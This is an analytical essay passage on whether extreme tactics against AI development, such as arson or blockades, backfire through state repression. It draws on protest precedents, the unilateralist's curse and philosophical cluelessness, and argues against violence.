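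Even so, the lawful movement kept winning campaigns. In 2008 about 63% of Californian voters supported a ban on some of the most restrictive cages for farm animals, after a campaign led by the Humane Society. The arsons had not made the cause too unpopular to win votes. The main organisations were also large enough to pay for lawyers, whereas small AI safety groups might find the same attention much harder to survive.

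Industry groups also used the fear of terrorism to protect themselves from embarrassment. In 2003 the American Legislative Exchange Council, through which companies and state legislators draft model laws, promoted an "Animal and Ecological Terrorism Act". It would have punished people for entering farms or laboratories to film, intending to defame the owners. The title referred to terrorism because of arson, but the filming provision was aimed at embarrassing footage, which businesses would have faced even without arson.

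### British law after Just Stop Oil

British protesters have faced new criminal laws more than accusations of terrorism. The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 set a maximum sentence of ten years for causing a public nuisance. The Public Order Act 2023 made it a crime to interfere with major infrastructure or to "lock on" (attach oneself to a person, an object or the ground to cause serious disruption).

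In July 2024 a judge sentenced Roger Hallam to five years in prison and four other people to four years each for planning Just Stop Oil's M25 blockade. The main evidence was a recorded video call in which they tried to recruit volunteers. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal cut Hallam's sentence to four years and the others' to between two and a half and three years. These were still exceptionally long terms for nonviolent protest in Britain.

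The new powers soon affected people who had nothing to do with climate change. On the morning of King Charles's coronation in May 2023, police arrested six organisers from Republic, which campaigns to abolish the monarchy. Republic had discussed its plans with the police for months. Officers thought the straps around its placards could be used for locking on. They held the organisers for most of the day, released them without charge, and later expressed regret.

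Ministers also used regulations to let police restrict any protest that caused "more than minor" disruption. Liberty, a civil rights organisation, challenged the rule, and the High Court found it unlawful in May 2024, after police had been able to use it for almost a year.

Just Stop Oil cannot have caused all of this, because the government introduced the 2022 law in March 2021, about a year before the group's first protests. Ministers first proposed the ban on locking on in late 2021, after another climate group, Insulate Britain, blocked motorways. The House of Lords rejected it, and ministers tried again in May 2022, a month after Just Stop Oil began blocking oil depots. The group may have helped the government pass the ban the second time, and many of the defendants came from the group.

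Established organisations such as Friends of the Earth remained free to campaign, and the M25 surveys suggest that Friends of the Earth gained sympathy during the blockade. But these organisations now have to plan marches under rules that give police more discretion. A radical flank can therefore make moderates more popular while making their protests legally riskier.

### When repression backfires

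Repression can also help its targets. In *Justice Ignited* (2007), the social scientist Brian Martin argues that an attack on a group backfires on the authorities only if people consider it unjust and find out about it. Officials can limit the outrage by concealing what they did or by discrediting the victims. Police violence at Selma met both conditions, because the marchers were peaceful and the country saw it on television. Secret monitoring usually doesn't meet the second condition until someone leaks the documents.

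Sutton, Butcher and Svensson (2014), in *Explaining political jiu-jitsu*, studied government violence against unarmed protesters in many countries. They found that the violence was more likely to draw more people into the streets if the protesters already belonged to a wider campaign. An established campaign can spread the news and give angry people something to join. Most AI safety groups are too small to do this well.

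Two recent British cases show punishment failing to deter, at least for a while. In September 2024, hours after a judge jailed two Just Stop Oil activists for throwing soup at a Van Gogh painting, three others threw soup at two Van Goghs. In July 2025, the government banned Palestine Action, a group that had damaged arms factories and military aircraft, as a terrorist organisation. The following month, police arrested 532 people at a single demonstration in London, most of them for holding signs in support of the group. Many of them had never damaged anything, and the ban gave them a simple way to show they thought the ban was unjust.

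People are less likely to sympathise with a target who has used violence. Few would see prosecuting a man accused of firebombing a family home as persecution. But if police used that attack to justify questioning residents who had complained about electricity bills, many people would probably side with the residents, especially because most Americans do not want a data centre nearby.

Repression may also push some peaceful activists towards violence. In *Repression and Dissent* (1998), the political scientist Will Moore found that dissidents in Peru and Sri Lanka tended to switch to violence when governments repressed nonviolent protest, and back to nonviolent protest when governments repressed violence. This is a good reason for authorities to treat a march very differently from arson. If both lead to a terrorism investigation, an activist has less to lose by choosing arson.

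The effect was strongest where an armed group was ready to recruit. In August 1971 the authorities in Northern Ireland began to imprison suspected republicans without trial. Soldiers relied on poor intelligence and arrested many people with no role in the Irish Republican Army (IRA). Deaths in the conflict rose from about 170 in 1971 to about 480 in 1972, though the IRA also gained recruits because soldiers killed unarmed marchers on Bloody Sunday.

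LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009) examined six British strategies in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992. Attacks clearly declined after only one of them, a large military operation in July 1972 that retook areas under IRA control. The results were generally more consistent with backlash than with deterrence.

American environmentalists responded differently. Large arsons became rare after the arrests of 2005 and 2006, although the main network had already broken up in 2001. No community sheltered the Earth Liberation Front the way parts of Northern Ireland sheltered the IRA, and people could also act through lawful environmental groups. The opponents of AI look much more like the American environmentalists in both respects.

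A crackdown can increase violence even if it reduces activism overall. For example, if police pressure makes 300 of 1,000 peaceful activists stay at home but convinces three others that only force will work, the movement is smaller but more dangerous. Lubrano warns that treating lawful critics as a security threat strengthens the most radical factions, because it confirms their claim that peaceful methods are useless. This is an expert's judgement, and nobody has measured the effect for AI. An AI company may contribute to this effect in a small way if it responds to complaints by using a service entrance to avoid protesters.

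### How much extreme acts are to blame

Estimating how much repression an attack caused requires subtracting what would have happened anyway. In a hypothetical case where an attack raised the chance that police would monitor a group from 70% to 90%, the attack would be responsible for 20 percentage points. The starting figure for AI was probably fairly high, because Memorandum 7, the Philadelphia alert and Anthropic's monitoring of protests all came before the firebombing.

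WIRED published its report less than seven weeks after the firebombing, so agencies may well have written much of the material before the attack. The dates of all 1,000 pages would better show how much the attack influenced the warnings. If fusion centers issued a few warnings a month before 10 April and dozens a month afterwards, the attack probably mattered a great deal. A steady number would suggest that analysts were mainly responding to the spread of data centre protests.

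Online threats are also extreme measures, and the Philadelphia analysts had read some. But they grouped these threats with boycotts and complaints about bills, which no appeal for moderation could have prevented. The precedents are similarly mixed. Arson led directly to Operation Backfire, and motorway blockades led directly to the offence of locking on. Extreme acts explain much less about the restrictions on undercover filming or the arrests at the coronation.

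Some pressure for tougher security comes from groups that want safer AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, has urged the Trump administration to classify AI as critical infrastructure, according to Boguslaw. That could help companies protect models from theft and sabotage. But after the protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline in 2016, more than a dozen states passed laws that used the critical infrastructure classification to increase penalties for trespassing near pipelines. Under similar laws for data centres, people who hold a peaceful sit-in would risk much harsher punishment.

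Most of the monitoring that journalists have described so far concerns opponents of data centres, not people who fear extinction. An attack by someone afraid of superintelligence could therefore do more immediate harm to residents opposing a local data centre than to AI safety researchers. An anarchist who burns a power cable could also prompt investigators to look into PauseAI. Neither group can prevent this by controlling its own members, because a category as broad as "anti-tech extremism" puts each under suspicion for what strangers do.

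## Whether the net effect can be judged in advance

Anyone who takes a drastic measure has to guess how voters, parties, rival developers and the police will respond, and some of these guesses will be wrong. Wrong guesses do harm more often when more people can act alone, because a blockade or an attack needs only one group that believes it will help.

### The unilateralist's curse

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for someone to take a harmful action when many well-meaning actors could each take it alone and their judgements vary. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many other landowners could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of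 farmland.

In their model, N actors all want to do what is best, but none knows the true value of an act. Each estimates it with a random error, as likely to be too high as too low, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the act is really harmful, each actor has some chance p of wrongly thinking it good. The chance that at least one of them acts is then

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If 20 groups each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The risk is this high even though no group is selfish or biased and on average 19 of the 20 judge correctly, because the most optimistic group decides for everyone.

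N, the number of people able to act, is much larger for acts that one person can commit. If a million people fear extinction from AI, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly deciding that an attack would help, the chance of at least one attack is about 63%. Real attackers may not fit a model of careful people making honest mistakes, as the claim of psychosis in the Altman case suggests. But the arithmetic shows why a movement can't prevent violence just by being sensible on average.

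### When groups make the same mistake

AI safety groups do not judge independently, because many of their members read the same essays and depend on the same donors. If all 20 groups reached the same conclusion every time, they would in effect be one group, and the chance of a harmful act would fall from 64% to 5%. If they formed four camps of five, each with one shared judgement, the chance would be 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%.

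Shared judgement also makes agreement less reassuring. The chance of a majority wrongly approving the act would be less than one in a billion if the 20 groups judged independently, but 5% if they all thought alike, because all 20 would then make the same mistake. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which 90% of people get their opinion from one guru. A majority opinion there is little better as evidence than the guru's own view. Similarly, endorsements of a ban from ten organisations whose leaders all learned from Yudkowsky are weaker evidence than endorsements from ten that reached the conclusion separately. The same is true when ten organisations avoid protest because one funder dislikes it. The commenter advises forming opinions separately but making important decisions together.

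### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues want people in this position to become less willing to act alone. Such people can start by sharing their evidence and reasoning with each other, though this takes time and may not produce agreement. Sharing is also more practical for lawful campaigns than for crimes, since people planning sabotage can hardly consult widely.

Another remedy is for each group to consider what the others' restraint implies. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, works through the reasoning. Suppose an act is equally likely to be good or bad, and five groups each judge it correctly 75% of the time. If one group favours the act and the other four have held back because they think it harmful, the chance that it is good is only 1 in 28, or about 4%. The group in favour should therefore hold back too. But if every group reasons this way,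 even those in favour hold back, so restraint no longer shows what a group thinks. In the stable outcome, groups that favour the act go ahead only some of the time.

People can also keep their own opinion but let someone else decide, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". They might obey existing laws, hold a vote among those able to act, or follow the likely result of such a vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its dangers. The halt lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

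The table compares four rules for 15 groups that each judge an act correctly 75% of the time, independently of one another. The figures for the second rule come from the post's formulas.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a good act does not |
|---|---|---|
| Each group follows its own judgement | 99% | almost 0% |
| Each group allows for the others' restraint | 43% | 18% |
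| The majority decides | 2% | 2% |
| All must agree | almost 0% | 99% |

A 2013 version of Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's *The Unilateralist's Curse* also recommends institutions that make it harder for anyone to act alone on matters of global importance. An AI treaty could be one such institution. But if any member could order an airstrike based on its own reading of the intelligence, the curse would apply to enforcement too, and the most alarmed government would decide when to attack.

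### What a rule of agreement can block

Waiting for everyone to agree creates the opposite problem, because one group can block a good plan. If each of 20 groups has a veto and a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good plan, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 64%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse and give the Security Council veto as an example. Violence by one member of a movement can also act as a veto, because it breaks the movement's agreement to remain peaceful.

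They also concede that people who defied their peers brought about much of what we now call progress. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It argues that anyone who wants to stop an act should point to its specific harms rather than rely on a general rule of conformity.

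Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They add that the unilateralist's curse may once have been useful because it offset a strong habit of deference. That habit still seems strong among politicians, some of whom praised Yudkowsky and Soares's book only in private. A rule against speaking out alone would make them even less likely to speak publicly. The case for relaxing the rule is much weaker for an attack, because its immediate harm is specific and obvious.

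The result of a vote also depends on who votes. Most of Ellsberg's colleagues had worked on the policy he exposed, so they were poor judges of whether to expose it. If only an AI company's employees could vote on leaking its safety records, the vote would have the same flaw. Bostrom and colleagues consider including everyone an act would affect. Judging by opinion polls, this larger group would support stricter AI rules, but nothing suggests it would support arson.

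### Effects that are hard to add up

These remedies assume that people judge an act's net effect at least slightly better than chance. Philosophers who write about cluelessness, the inability to tell which of two acts has better consequences overall, question this assumption.

Some ignorance about an action's effects is harmless. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) repeats a story that a boy named Johann Kühberger saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning. The rescue may have had terrible results, but Kühberger had no more reason to expect that saving the boy would lead to a dictator than that letting him drown would. Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that possibilities like these cancel out when someone decides what to do.

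She thinks the problem is real when there are systematic reasons to expect good effects, systematic reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. A road blockade fits this description because it tends to attract attention and also to annoy people, and there is no reason to assume these two effects are equal.

One response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. The measure described earlier breaks even at a 20% chance of backfire, with an expected gain of 0.1 percentage points against a possible loss of 0.5. If the evidence shows only that this chance lies between 10% and 50%, the measure's expected effect ranges from cutting risk by 0.05 points to raising it by 0.15. Mogensen defends a rule under which one act is preferable to another only if it does better on every reasonable set of probabilities. Under that rule, neither taking the measure nor refraining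 is preferable.

### Why moderates face the same doubt

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni's post *Quotes* collects warnings about backfire in AI safety, though few concern extreme measures. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, says that research on making AI safe could draw people away from a better approach or persuade them that the problem is solved. He adds that even a good researcher might do net harm by annoying the wrong person. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggests that safety research might also help a small group use an obedient AI to seize power.

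Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, argues that fixing the dangers company leaders understand may do harm by making them willing to release a system sooner, which would leave less time to address dangers they don't understand. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, says a few companies would be easier to coordinate and regulate than many, but would also hold enormous power. Wiblin, who interviewed Toner, notes that informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 0.1% to 50%, so they disagree about which of these dangers to accept.

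Some of these problems have practical remedies. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) advises governments to support alignment work specifically when it reduces the risk of accidents or misuse. DiGiovanni's doubt goes further, because he thinks that nobody can weigh such effects against the benefits without making an arbitrary choice, and that there are probably other effects nobody has thought of yet.

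DiGiovanni (2026) gives the full argument in a summary also titled *Cluelessness*. To prefer one act for the sake of everyone, now and in the future, a person needs grounds for thinking that its total expected consequences are better. He thinks people today understand those consequences too vaguely to have such grounds for any pair of acts. This includes inaction, because a researcher who stays out of politics also affects which laws pass and who speaks for the cause.

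DiGiovanni's argument concerns only the attempt to do the most good for everyone. Honesty and compassion still matter, so he rejects the conclusion that a campaigner may as well try anything. If nobody can tell whether an attack would help humanity, the attacker loses the only excuse for ignoring the ordinary reasons against killing people.

### Replies to the doubt

Many people would rather make a rough estimate than give up comparing acts. Greaves allows that this may be correct, and Gregory Lewis defends a version of it in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023). He thinks the probabilities involved are fragile, meaning that new evidence could easily change them, but that people can still use them. Forecasters do better than chance on hard questions about world politics, and Lewis thinks similar methods can give guesses about which act to prefer that are at least better than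 nothing. DiGiovanni answers that success at near-term forecasting is weak evidence of skill at predicting how superintelligence will affect the distant future.

Others expect unknown harms and unknown benefits to cancel out. DiGiovanni replies that discovering a new harm should change what we expect of the harms still undiscovered, so the two sides need not stay balanced. When a commenter suggested correcting the estimate in the direction of the new evidence, he said the evidence pointed in several directions.

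People also disagree about how often a discovery reverses a verdict. The questioner in *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip* rejects one of DiGiovanni's examples, the early campaign to warn people about AI. DiGiovanni says the campaign presumably seemed clearly good at the time, but the questioner guesses that most of those involved already thought it might do harm. If so, Altman's later remark that Yudkowsky had sped up AI development confirmed an existing worry more than it overturned a confident belief.

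Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, suggest basing decisions on the people whose interests an act predictably affects and setting the others aside. This counts clearly against an attack, which certainly harms its victims but affects future generations in unknown ways. Kollin and colleagues argue that the approach favours near-term aims, though people who expect AI to cause a disaster soon could still count everyone now alive. Its main weakness is that it can rank option A above B, B above C and C above A. Impartial Partially (2026), in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, defends a version that considers each person separately.

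DiGiovanni accepts that people can trust their intuitions about a problem if they understand it well and have succeeded with similar ones. A campaigner might meet that standard when predicting whether a blockade will lose a bill five votes, but not when predicting how the bill will affect humanity in a thousand years. Doubt about such predictions is therefore weakest for the early stages of backfire, such as lost votes and new arrests, and grows as the chain of effects gets longer.

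### Mistakes that can be corrected

People who can't predict an effect well can still prefer mistakes they can correct. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, legislators wrote a milder bill and passed it the next year. A killing cannot be undone, and the survivors of an attack cannot be made to forget it. A lost reputation can sometimes be recovered. Attitudes to animals recovered within six months of the Grand National protests, but an official who has stopped taking calls from AI safety groups may never start again.

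Some laws are harder to correct than that veto suggests. Karnofsky warns that giving a government the option to act carries risk, because nobody knows who will hold power later or how they will use it. A future president could repurpose an agency created to enforce an AI ban, and officials rarely give up powers willingly.

Reversibility matters more when people can learn something by waiting. Suppose a measure is equally likely to backfire or to cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and a year of surveys and small trials would reveal which. Waiting then gives a 50% chance of that cut if the measure can still work a year later, so the expected reduction in risk is 1 point multiplied by the chance that it can.

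| If the measure backfires, it | Value of acting now, in points | Acting now beats waiting if |
|---|---|---|
| adds 0.2 points, because people soon reverse it | 0.9 | the chance that a year is too late exceeds 10% |
| adds 1 point | 0.5 | that chance exceeds 50% |
| adds 3 points | −0.5 | never |

Waiting is worth less if nobody uses the time to gather evidence. DiGiovanni says some people might find it justified to save resources until the situation is clearer. But he doubts that leaving the problem to the future escapes his argument, because people can't control their effects on the future precisely enough or compare outcomes they can picture only vaguely. A commenter in a discussion titled *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* says that a growing stock of money could attract groups with military or political power.

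### Does urgency favour riskier acts?

People who expect superintelligence within a few years often say there is no time for caution. The table partly supports this. If there is a 20% chance that a year's delay is too long, campaigners should try the reversible measure now but wait on the second. If the chance is 60%, they should take the second now as well. The third measure isn't justified however urgent the situation is, because it makes things worse on average, while doing nothing is worth zero.

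A short deadline also makes some kinds of backfire more serious. A movement with only five months left cannot recover from six months of public anger, as it could if it had ten years. Radicals who hope to change public debate gradually may also succeed too late. Urgency favours measures that work quickly, which are not always the most drastic ones. An AI company could agree to an extra safety test within weeks, whereas a global treaty might take years to negotiate.

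The unilateralist's curse applies to deadlines too. If 20 groups estimate how much time is left, and each plans to do something desperate once it seems too late for persuasion, the group with the most alarming estimate will act first, possibly while the average estimate still leaves years for other methods. Before acting, its members should ask the other groups why they are still waiting.
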